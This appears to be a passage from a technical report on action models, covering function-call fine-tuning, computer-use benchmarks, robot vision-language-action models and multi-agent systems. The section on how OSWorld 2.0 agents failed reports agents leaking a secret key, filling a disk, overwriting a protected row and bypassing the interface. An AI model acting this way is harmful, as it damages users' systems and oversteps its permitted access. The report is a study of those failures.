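| Mistral 7B | 0.821 → 0.884 | 0.19 → 0.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.772 → 0.969 | 0.65 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.911 → 0.942 | 0.62 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.925 → 0.951 | 0.72 → 0.79 |

Every model improved, but Llama 3.3, which had the highest scores on both tests before fine-tuning, gained relatively little. DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model without this fine-tuning, scored higher than any of the specialized models on Salesforce's function-call test (0.83) but lower than all of them on NexusRaven.

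The quality of the data mattered as much as its subject. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mixtral on the raw trajectories, without first cleaning and converting them, its function-call accuracy fell from 0.65 before training to 0.44 afterward.

### Is an action model a new architecture?

The action models whose training is documented use the same kind of network as LLMs. Adept described ACT-1 as a transformer. Microsoft's model is Mistral-7B with different parameter values. The team added one layer, but it belongs to the reward model, which is used only to score actions during training. Zhang and colleagues load their models with standard software for next-token prediction. The definitions from Salesforce and Microsoft are consistent with this. Salesforce calls action models a specialized subset of LLMs, and Wang and colleagues at Microsoft call them LLMs equipped to perform actions.

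Some developers do alter the network. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2024) built a system for operating Android apps that combines a small "Action Transformer" with a fine-tuned vision-language model, an LLM that also accepts images. They call the architecture novel, and the combination is new, but they designed it to reduce computation on a phone, and the added network is another transformer. The case for new components is stronger in robots, because motor commands are continuous quantities, and some robot models have a separate component to output them. The r1 is hard to classify because Rabbit describes the software around the model in more detail than the model itself.

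An action model for software is therefore best understood as an LLM with new training data and outputs. Any developer of a general LLM can add the same kind of data, which weakens the case for action models as a separate line of successors. The remaining case is mostly economic. Wang and colleagues recommend a specialized model where GPT-4o would be too slow or too expensive, and their live test supports that recommendation better than it supports a claim that the specialized model is more capable.

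## How well do action models operate computers?

The best general LLMs now complete short desktop tasks more often than people did in the original human test, and more often than any model built only for computer use. They are much less reliable at work that takes a person an hour or more. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests such work, the best result as of December 2026 is 44% of tasks fully completed.

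### From screenshot to click

A computer-use model runs in the same kind of loop as a coding agent, but the harness sends it a new screenshot after each action, and the model responds with clicks and typing. XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong describes a typical setup in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The harness paused for three seconds after each action and stopped the agent after 500 steps. Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the others wrote Python commands, so a click on a "Submit" button might be written as pyautogui.click(812, 430).

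The two numbers are the position of the click in pixels. Researchers call finding that position in a picture "grounding". Microsoft's Word model avoided grounding by reading a numbered list of controls. But almost every system in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for an earlier version of the test, works without such a list.

Grounding has improved quickly. The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark tests whether a model can locate and click the right element on a screen, according to the software company MindStudio. OpenAI reports a score of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent with Astra's score would still miss about one target in fourteen. After a miss, the next screenshot shows an unchanged page or the wrong menu, and the model has to notice this and try something else.

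Accurate grounding does not help if the screen changes before the click. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up that a person would close easily drifts across a hotel booking page. The agent locates the close button correctly, but the button has moved by the time the harness clicks.

### Short tasks

The original OSWorld, which XLANG Lab and its partners released in April 2024, has 369 tasks in real desktop software. A program checks the computer's final state, so an agent can complete a task by any route. *OSWorld* reports that people completed 72.4% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.2%. The models struggled mainly with grounding (locating the right element on the screen) and with knowing how the software worked.

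Some of the failures came from flaws in the test. Websites had changed their layout or blocked automated visitors, and some instructions had several reasonable readings. One task asked for a custom background in the code editor VS Code. The designers had marked it impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 such problems.

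On the repaired version, the best general model scored 43.9% in July 2025. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed the human figure in April 2026 with 73.1%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August. Anthropic's own measurement, which R&D World (2026) reported in June, was similar at 85.0%. The comparison with people is approximate because the human figure comes from the unrepaired tasks.

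These scores cover only simple work. The median task took a person about two minutes, and few tasks involved more than two applications.

### Tasks that take an hour or more

OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If evidence is missing, the agent should ask the user, played by another model.

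Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. According to Epoch AI, the strict score is the share of tasks in which a model passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task. The table gives some of the first results, with the cost per completed task calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Strict score | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
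|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | about $195 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | about $52 |

MiniMax M3 completed only five tasks, and a user would have to find those five among 108 attempts, so it is less of a bargain than it looks in the last column. GPT-5.5 matched Opus 4.7's partial score with a quarter of the output tokens but completed fewer tasks.

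GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in this comparison completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, which the team defines as an average partial score above 0.7. Some of the others required quick reactions or a careful look at an edited image.

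### How the agents failed

XLANG Lab found that the agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. Their trouble was keeping track of the whole task.

Agents would read a required file format or naming rule at the start of a task and ignore it hundreds of steps later. In the expense task, Opus 4.7 collected much of the right evidence but got the exact daily allowances and attachments wrong in the claim it submitted. The team attributes such errors to agents keeping the state of the task only in their reasoning or in compressed summaries of it.

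Action models can miss information while operating a computer. In one purchasing task, chat messages change the budget and the list of approved vendors while the agent is working. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed one colleague's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row.

**Guessing.** A visa application lacked evidence of the applicant's finances. The weaker agents submitted it incomplete, although they could have asked the simulated user.

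Agents often skipped checks and treated submitting a form as proof that it was correct. In a design task, they worked from an engineering drawing and built a metal bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem but continued with its plan.

*OSWorld 2.0* also classifies what the agents were doing throughout each run. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them. Since they left most tasks unfinished, they were probably missing many of their errors. The paper therefore names monitoring and self-repair as promising areas for improvement.

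Some agents took careless actions to finish a step. One uploaded a project to a code-hosting site with a secret access key still in it. Another filled the disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio when only 398 megabytes were free. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, for example by extracting data from a web page's internal state.

These observations are all of models from the first half of 2026, and developers have since worked on the same weaknesses. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks the user when the answer could change the outcome, and takes in new requirements without dropping the original task. On OpenAI's set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, Astra caused a bad outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Although OpenAI was testing its own product, the drop from Sol to Astra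 is large.

### Why the newest scores can't be ranked

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly after June. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Anthropic reported a partial score of 77.9% and a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The two partial scores are not directly comparable because the companies ran different versions of the benchmark. OpenAI used a subset of the tasks that works without internet access. Steel.dev, which tracks results on the benchmark, points out that Anthropic changed some tasks and some of the grading.

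The published results for a single model, Claude Opus 5, give an idea of how much such choices matter.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at the model's launch | 70.6% | not given |
| Benchmark authors, offline subset | 70.2% | not given |
| Anthropic, in its comparison with Fable 5.1 | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Snorkel AI, lower result | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Snorkel AI, higher result | 77.7% | 44.3% |

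The third row comes from Tabbit's copy of Anthropic's launch table. The last two come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. Both results are for the highest effort setting. The partial scores differ by more than nine points, almost twice the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

Astra and Fable 5.1 can also be compared by their leads over Opus 5. Astra scored 2.4 points more than Opus 5 on the offline subset, and Fable 5.1 scored 2.5 points more in Anthropic's comparison. By this rough measure, Astra and Fable 5.1 are about level.

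Snorkel AI's higher result for Opus 5 is the 44% mentioned at the start. If a completed task counts as 100%, Opus 5 passed an average of about 60% of the checkpoints in the tasks it did not complete, compared with 43% for Opus 4.8. The newer model finishes more tasks and gets further in the ones it fails.

As of early December, Snorkel AI lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. It does list both on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, where GPT-6.2 Astra passed 47.5% and Fable 5.2 passed 46.9%. OpenAI reports a larger lead, 5.5 points, on the test's partial score, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). However, only about a third of the test's public tasks rely mainly on graphical software, so it is a weaker test of computer use than OSWorld 2.0.

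### Were the specialists absorbed?

The official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard sorts its entries into three types. A general model can operate computers as well as do other things, such as hold a conversation or write code. A specialized model is trained specifically to operate computers. An agentic framework combines one or more models in a fixed workflow, often with a general model that plans and a specialized one that does the grounding. The table shows the best verified result of each type at four dates.

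| Date | General model | Specialized model | Agentic framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | OpenCUA-32B, 34.8% | CoACT-1, 60.8% |
| End of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | DeepMiner-Mano-72B, 53.9% | Agent S3, 72.6% |
| End of April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 73.1% | Holo3, 80.4% | OpenAPA, 78.3% |
| Early August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Holo3, 80.4% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% |

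Specialized models trailed general models at three of the four dates. The exception was April 2026, when H Company's Holo3 led the whole board. Its lead may partly reflect who submitted results, since the board has no entry for some strong general models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. By August, Fable 5 was more than five points ahead of Holo3.

The companies that built early specialized models also added computer use to their general models. OpenAI's specialized computer-use-preview scored 31.3% in July 2025. Less than a year later, its general model GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% by OpenAI's own measurement. ByteDance's specialized UI-TARS-2 reached 53.1% in October 2025, and the company's general model Seed-1.8 reached 61.9% that December. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a large language model, but the card's review of training data includes a part on computer-use environments.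 Specialists have lost their separate place on the leaderboard, but developers still train the leading general models to act, so in that sense these are action models too.

Frameworks have also lost much of their lead over general models. In July 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 completed 23.0% of tasks alone and 51.0% in a framework with Jedi-7B, a small specialized model. An LLM that can find buttons by itself benefits less from such a pairing. The best framework led the best general model by 17 points in August 2025 and by 4 a year later.

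The software around a model still helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% inside a framework called Pointer Agent. Part of that gain may come from the framework's ability to write and run code, which the board does not allow for models tested alone.

The remaining argument for specialist models is that they cost less to run, but there is little evidence for this. The official board does not record what a run costs. Holo3's full name is Holo3-35B-A3B, which by convention means 35 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token. That should make each token cheap, but the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens and steps the model needs.

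Cost figures for OSWorld 2.0 don't settle the matter either. Simular, another company that helped build the benchmark, reports that its agent Sai completed 28% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. That is less than a sixth of the figure for Opus 4.8, although Sai is a newer system and Simular ran the test itself. Sai also combines neural networks with explicit rules, so its result is weak evidence about specialized models on their own.

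## How do action models control robots?

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are language models that robot developers have trained to take in camera images and output short stretches of movement. Developers chose this design because a robot's commands are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, and its arm may keep moving while the model computes. A desktop agent, by comparison, can wait several seconds for its next screenshot. VLAs can handle many tasks well after training on demonstrations of them, but they still fail at most unfamiliar tasks in ordinary buildings.

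### From camera image to movement

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. The model receives images from up to four cameras, two of them on the robot's wrists, along with the robot's joint positions and a text prompt. The prompt names the task, such as peeling vegetables, and the next step, such as picking up the peeler. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, adapted from Google's Gemma 3, processes this input. A second transformer with 860 million parameters, called the action expert, uses the first model's internal values to generate a chunk of 50 future commands.

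Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 commands covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new chunk based on newer images.

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a model as a conditional probability, which in slightly simplified notation is

π(A | I, ℓ, q), with A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H)

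Here, *I* stands for the camera images, *ℓ* for the instruction, *q* for the joint positions and *A* for a chunk of *H* actions. Training is mostly imitation, as in the second phase of Microsoft's Word model. People steer robots by remote control, and training raises the probability the model assigns to the chunks they produced.

π0.7 also learns from failed attempts. Each recording carries labels for its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, and the model receives these labels as part of the prompt. When the robot is at work, the prompt always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues found that a version trained without the labels did worse on every task in that comparison.

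### Ways of representing movement

Google's RT-2, which introduced the term VLA in 2023, represented movements as tokens. A developer can divide the range of each joint or coordinate into, say, 256 intervals and assign a token to each interval. A language model can then output movements without any change to the network. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, used the same method. The method is slow because the network must run once for each token, so fifty commands of seven numbers each take 350 runs. The largest RT-2 ran at 1 to 3 steps a second and OpenVLA at about 6, according to Kadam and Parsa.

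FAST, a method from 2025, compresses a robot's movement before converting it into tokens. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which describes a curve as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth arm movement consists mostly of slow waves, so a few tokens can describe it. This made training up to five times faster.

Video of people at work is plentiful, but it contains no record of joint angles or motor commands. Researchers can still use it to train action models by means of latent actions, which are short codes that represent the change between two video frames. One network produces the codes, and the action model learns to predict them. A small decoder, trained on robot data, translates the codes into motor commands. *DreamDojo* (2026) uses such codes to train a robot world model on human video.

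Many leading VLAs now generate the numbers directly, with a separate output network. Physical Intelligence's π0 introduced such a network, called an action expert, in 2024, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, followed in 2025. Both use flow matching, which turns random noise into a complete chunk of actions over several passes and is closely related to the diffusion methods that generate images.

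### Flow matching

Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, set out the method for a VLA from the Chinese company Xiaomi. During training, the program takes a recorded chunk A, draws random noise ε of the same size and blends the two:

Ã = τ · A + (1 − τ) · ε

The number τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. The network receives the blend and has to predict the direction from the noise to the movement. Training minimizes the squared error:

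L(θ) = average of ‖ vθ(Ã, τ, I, ℓ, q) − (A − ε) ‖²

The function vθ is the network's prediction, θ is the network's parameters, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the chunk.

If a joint angle has a recorded value of 0.6 and a noise value of −0.4, the correct direction is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. At τ = 0.5, the network receives the blend, 0.1, and should output 1.0. When the trained model controls a robot, it has no recording, so it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps, each time adding 0.2 times the predicted direction. If the noise is again −0.4 and every prediction is 1.0, the joint angle ends at 0.6.

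A network could also output the numbers in one pass, which is faster and works well for narrow tasks. But a task can often be done with more than one good movement. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that minimizes squared error in one pass will output the average of the two paths, which hits the cup. With flow matching, different noise can lead to different complete movements, some to the left and some to the right.

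### One network or two speeds

In π0, the action expert can draw on the vision-language model at every layer, so Kadam and Parsa count the two as a single network. They call GR00T N1 a dual system. Its vision-language model runs 10 times a second and passes a summary of the situation to an action module, which issues 120 commands a second. Google's Gemini Robotics likewise splits the work between a model in a data center and a decoder on the robot.

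A slow model can control a fast robot because it plans commands in chunks. But the robot pauses if it has to wait for the next chunk, and if it keeps moving instead, the new chunk may start from a position the arm has already left, making the arm jerk. Real-time chunking, a 2025 method, joins the chunks smoothly by keeping the commands that will run during the computation and generating only the rest of the new chunk. Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds for the same reason.

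The computation also needs powerful hardware. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every VLA whose hardware is named runs on a desktop or data-center processor. Computers built into robots run only the smaller part of a split system.

Some systems separate planning from movement. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025) had an LLM translate a spoken request into a formal planning problem. A conventional solver found the steps, a person could revise them, and standard motion-planning software moved the arm. They call the result a large action model, although they trained no action model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both from autumn 2026, also control robot arms by writing and running code rather than outputting motor commands directly.

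### Models that predict video and actions together

A VLA learns about physics mainly from recorded robot actions. A world-action model starts from a network that generates video, and learns to predict what the cameras will show as well as what the robot should do:

p(O, A | I, ℓ)

O stands for the next several video frames, and the other symbols are as before. Proponents expect such models to need fewer recorded actions, because ordinary video already shows how objects fall, slide and bend.

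*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) argues that VLAs cope well with new objects and instructions but struggle with physical motions absent from their training. The paper presents NVIDIA's DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 500 hours of varied robot data. On unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar surroundings, it made more than twice as much progress on average as leading VLAs. After each chunk, DreamZero replaces the video frames it predicted with real camera images, so prediction errors do not build up. Generating video takes so much computation that the team had to make the system 38 times faster to reach about 7 control steps a second.

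Joint prediction also gives developers more ways to instruct a robot. PEWAM, a small model with 71.5 million parameters, generates object and arm movements as separate streams. Its developers can fix the path an object should take and let the model find a suitable arm movement, or fix the arm movement and let the model predict what happens to the object. In *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) extracted object paths from single videos of people doing a task. A real arm then completed 36 of 40 trials, compared with 22 when the same network received only the video's last frame as a goal. Both versions were world-action models, so the result supports describing tasks as object paths but does not show that world-action models outperform VLAs.

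The evidence for world-action models as a class is mixed. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Guo and colleagues report success rates of 74.5% for Xiaomi's VLA and 67.1% for Cosmos Policy, a world-action model. Such models differ in data and size as well as design, and Kadam and Parsa found few controlled comparisons of models with and without video prediction. The two families are also converging. π0.7 counts as a VLA, but it can use a separate 14-billion-parameter model that generates images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

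### Tests in unfamiliar places

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs and three general LLMs on real robots in September and October 2026. In the open part of the study, operators at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories, made up tasks with whatever objects were at hand. Two systems then tried each task in turn, and the operator did not know which was which. The models had not been trained on these tasks.

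After 5,699 such comparisons, no system had a success rate above 13% in any of six task categories, such as picking up and placing objects or opening and closing things. Together, the systems succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that operators rated between 1 and 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10.

In 901 direct comparisons between a general LLM and a vision-language-action model (VLA), the LLM made more progress in 394, the VLA in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led their VLA opponents by an average of 12.1 and 11.0 percentage points of task progress, while Grok 4.7 trailed by 7.5. Claude Fable 5.2's strong score on the simulated RoboDojo tasks had also suggested that general LLMs can compete with VLAs, and these comparisons extend that finding to real robots.

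The VLAs did far better after training for specific tasks. Nguyen and colleagues trained each one on 100 demonstrations per task, with five tasks for each type of robot, and ran 25 trials per task. The table gives the share of trials completed.

| Model | SO-101, a cheap single arm | Franka, a research arm | YAM, two arms | Unitree G1, a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.6% | 84.0% | 93.6% | 0% |
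| GR00T N1.7 | 82.4% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 59.2% | 54.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| G0.5 | 40.0% | 16.0% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 36.8% | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0% |

The models' rankings changed sharply from robot to robot. They also changed with the test, since π0.5 came first on the Franka arm after this training but last of the five VLAs in the open comparisons. Each robot had its own five tasks, so the table can't show how much of the difference between robots came from their bodies and how much from the tasks. Still, a developer who tested models on only one robot could easily misjudge which is best.

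Data from one robot is hard to reuse on another because their bodies differ. The same joint angles put two different arms in different places, and a humanoid also has to keep its balance. Xiaomi's team reduces the problem by recording each movement relative to the gripper's current position, so that "forward" has the same values on every machine. Some skills already transfer. π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of long, heavy arms for which it had no laundry data, and did about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with those arms.

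Results from different laboratories are even harder to compare, because rooms, objects and starting positions differ. Simulation removes these differences, but a model can learn a fixed scene so closely that it fails when the scene changes. OpenVLA and π0 both scored above 90% on the popular LIBERO benchmark but fell to 0% when researchers moved the objects slightly. In another test with several models, a different camera angle or starting pose cut success rates from about 95% to less than 30%.

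### Does more data help predictably?

Robot models have no source of training data comparable to the web's trillions of words. Collecting data by remote control is limited by how fast people can operate the robots, and many of the recordings are nearly alike. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that much of a robot dataset therefore behaves like repeated data. Xiaomi's team collected over 100,000 hours of data by having people use handheld grippers fitted with cameras instead of operating robots.

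Guo and colleagues measured the effect of this data by training one model on different amounts of it, up to about 20,000 hours. They then gave every version the same further training on robot data and tested it on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes and tidying a sofa. The jobs were in the training data, but the rooms and objects were new to the model.

| Hours of handheld-gripper data | Success rate in new rooms |
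|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| about 2,500 | 53% |
| about 10,000 | 69% |
| about 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 points and the last 10,000 added 6. Increasing the total eightfold, from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, cut failures roughly in half. Guo and colleagues see no sign of saturation, but they do not report how many trials they ran, so the size of the last gain is uncertain. With the same 20,000 hours, success also rose with model size, from 61% at 2.6 billion parameters to 79% at 10.5 billion.

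*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) found a similar rise between 3,000 and 20,000 hours, on 25 tasks and three types of robot.

Dyna Robotics (2026) trained DYNA-2, a world-action model, on over a million hours of first-person human video. The company says that performance improves smoothly and predictably with each added hour. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that, after some further training on robot data, the overall score on 14 tasks was 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The score rose by an average of 11 points with each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, reaching 90% would take over 2,000 times as much video.

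The average also hides sudden changes on individual tasks. The success rate for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. A developer could have predicted the average fairly well from the smaller runs, but not the lockbox result.

How much data a task needs depends heavily on the accuracy it requires. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including inserting a peg, and found that the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of demonstrations. In a power law, each doubling of the data multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. Tightening the required precision raised the amount of data needed much more steeply:

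log N = k / (P − c) + b

N is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, and P is the permitted error. The paper fits the constant c separately for each task, and k and b are the slope and intercept of the fitted line. As P approaches c, the required data grows without limit. A robot that can put a cup on a table may therefore need far more data to insert a plug into a socket.

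Action models gain more from varied training data than from more of the same data. In an experiment described in *Physical AI*, success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of environments and objects, while the benefit of extra demonstrations leveled off. *Teach and Grow* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about robot scaling studies in general. The easiest measure of progress is prediction error on recordings kept out of training, but *Physical AI* calls it a weak guide to success on a moving robot, where every action changes what the model sees next.

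### What robots inherit from language models

Most of a typical VLA comes from a language model. In Xiaomi's 5.1-billion-parameter version, 4.4 billion parameters belong to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and the rest form another transformer. The training follows the same order as an LLM's. Xiaomi's team continues some next-token training so that the model keeps its knowledge of language and images. Physical Intelligence protects this knowledge by preventing the action expert's training errors from altering the vision-language model.

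The inherited knowledge is not enough by itself. The version Xiaomi trained without handheld-gripper data started from the same Qwen3-VL model and had the same later training on robots, yet it succeeded only 26% of the time. Kadam and Parsa report that adding web data to π0.5's training helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. World-action models inherit less from LLMs because they usually start from a video generator.

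General LLMs may still take over part of this field, as they took over desktop use from specialized models. In *RoboColosseum*, though, Nguyen and colleagues included general LLMs only in the open comparisons and did not test them against VLAs trained for a specific task, such as π0.5, which scored 93.6% on the two-armed robot.

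## How does a multi-agent system work?

In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and exchange information. The agents are usually ordinary LLMs, often copies of the same one, so developers can build this kind of successor by changing only the system around the model. At first, developers decided in advance how the agents would divide the work. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has since trained a model to decide this itself.

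### The definition

Kim and colleagues describe any agent system by four components:

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

- A is the set of agents, which has at least two members in a multi-agent system.
- E is the environment in which they all act, such as the web, a company's files or a code repository.
- C is the communication structure, which specifies who can send messages to whom.
- Ω is the orchestration policy. It determines how the system combines the agents' results, whether an orchestrator can overrule a sub-agent, whether memory carries over from one round to the next, and when the work stops.

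Each agent consists of a model, a set of possible tool calls, a memory and a rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. It runs in its own loop, as Codex does, and has only its own history and whatever other agents send it. An LLM that rereads and corrects its own work still counts as one agent, because all of this happens in one loop.

The agents in a team may differ only in their instructions and tools. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) presents a research system in which the harness gives a sub-agent a new prompt and new tools with each assignment, so the same process can search the web first and review findings later.

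### Four arrangements

Kim and colleagues compared four communication structures. The last column of the table gives the extra tokens each one used, relative to a single agent.

| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Where the final answer comes from | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody, except that each agent sends its result to an aggregator | The aggregator joins the results together | 58% |
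| Centralized | The orchestrator and each sub-agent | The orchestrator checks and combines the results, over one or more rounds | 285% |
| Decentralized | Every agent and every other agent | The agents debate until they agree | 263% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each sub-agent, plus some sub-agents with one another | The orchestrator combines the results | 515% |

The aggregator in the independent arrangement does not compare the results or take a vote. Kim and colleagues kept it simple to measure the effect of parallel work alone. Whether any of the four arrangements does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task.

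Some real systems don't fit any of the rows exactly. When Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, the agents coordinated through the project's files. According to course slides from UT Austin, an agent claimed a task by adding a small file with its name to a shared repository, where the others could find it. This method requires no orchestrator or direct messages.

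### One question from start to finish

Anthropic asked its centralized research system to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer. The multi-agent system found it by dividing the job among sub-agents.

The orchestrator first gets the list of companies, because it can't divide the work without one. It then starts, say, five sub-agents and assigns each a fifth of the list. Starting a sub-agent is a tool call like any other. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists four settings that the orchestrator chooses for each new sub-agent: its role, the model that runs it, the tools it can use, and its local context, which contains its part of the task. The instructions have to be complete, because the sub-agent has no access to the original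 conversation. If the user wants only current directors, for example, the orchestrator must pass that on.

Each sub-agent now searches on its own. In the coding agent Pi, for example, every sub-agent is a separate operating-system process, according to the source-code analysis in *Harness Engineering* (2026). Pi runs up to four at once, and the parent agent can't send them messages while they work.

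When a sub-agent finishes, it returns a table of names and sources but not the pages it read. The orchestrator looks for missing companies and contradictions, such as when one source lists a director and another reports that the director has left. It can start another sub-agent to check. It then merges the five tables into one answer.

Many systems add a check at the end. Anthropic's system makes a separate pass for citations, according to *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*. In *ArcticSwarm*, the harness gives the orchestrator a tool for sending its report only after earlier checks. An audit follows the report. If the audit leaves two points unverified or finds one contradicted, the harness removes the tool and gives the orchestrator another turn, in which it can create new tasks.

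Combining the results seems to be the hardest part for current models. Gao and colleagues had an LLM rate how well ten models divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Combining received the lowest ratings. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), another test of orchestrators, scores only the combined answer, so an orchestrator that forwards correct reports without combining them can still fail.

### What separate contexts buy

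Five sub-agents can search at once, which saves time. Their separate contexts also make room for more material. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a sub-agent that reads a customer's full order history and returns only the 50 to 100 tokens the main agent needs. Five sub-agents with 100,000 tokens each can cover half a million tokens. The number of match scores in attention grows with the square of the context's length, so the five sub-agents need about a fifth as many as one agent with all the material in a single context.

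Agents with separate contexts can also pursue different ideas. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent working for hours on an open-ended problem tends to settle on one approach and make small edits to it. The paper attributes this partly to the agent's growing history, which is full of refinements to that approach. In the paper's system, an orchestrator receives summaries of every attempt, while many sub-agents start with a fresh context and see only the version of the program they have to improve.

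Virk and colleagues compared this design with CORAL, a system in which agents share their findings through a common memory. CORAL's agents also converged, because they abandoned their own ideas once they read that another agent had a better solution. In one case study on making an LLM generate text faster, the system with separate contexts reached 4.58 times the original speed after about 11 hours, while CORAL reached 2.26 times after about 12. The team ran each method only once per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but convergence is a plausible explanation for CORAL's smaller gain.

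A fresh context also helps an agent check another agent's work, for a similar reason. A reviewer that has not read the writer's reasoning is less likely to repeat the writer's assumptions. The check is only partly independent if both agents run on the same model, since they may miss the same errors.

### What they cost

Every sub-agent has to read its own instructions and background. If five of them each need 10,000 tokens of background, the system processes 50,000 tokens before any of them starts its task. Messages add more, which is why the arrangements in the table use so many extra tokens.

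Agents also lose information when they pass messages to each other. A sub-agent that condenses a long document into a paragraph has to guess what the orchestrator will need. Anthropic therefore recommends giving a subtask its own context mainly when it produces a lot of text that is mostly irrelevant to the main task, and when there are clear criteria for what to extract.

Some facts are missing from every agent's report because they only appear when the parts are examined together. In a debugging example from the UT Austin slides, two files each work alone but fail in combination. If two agents each test one file, both will correctly report that nothing is wrong.

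### Two limits on the size of a team

In a decentralized team of n agents, each of the n members can talk to n − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the number of two-way channels is

n(n − 1) / 2

If every agent communicates with every other, ten agents need 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 channels. If one of the ten is an orchestrator and the others communicate only with it, nine are enough. Moonshot's largest teams, with one orchestrator and 300 sub-agents, would need 45,150 channels if every agent communicated with every other, but the centralized arrangement needs only 300.

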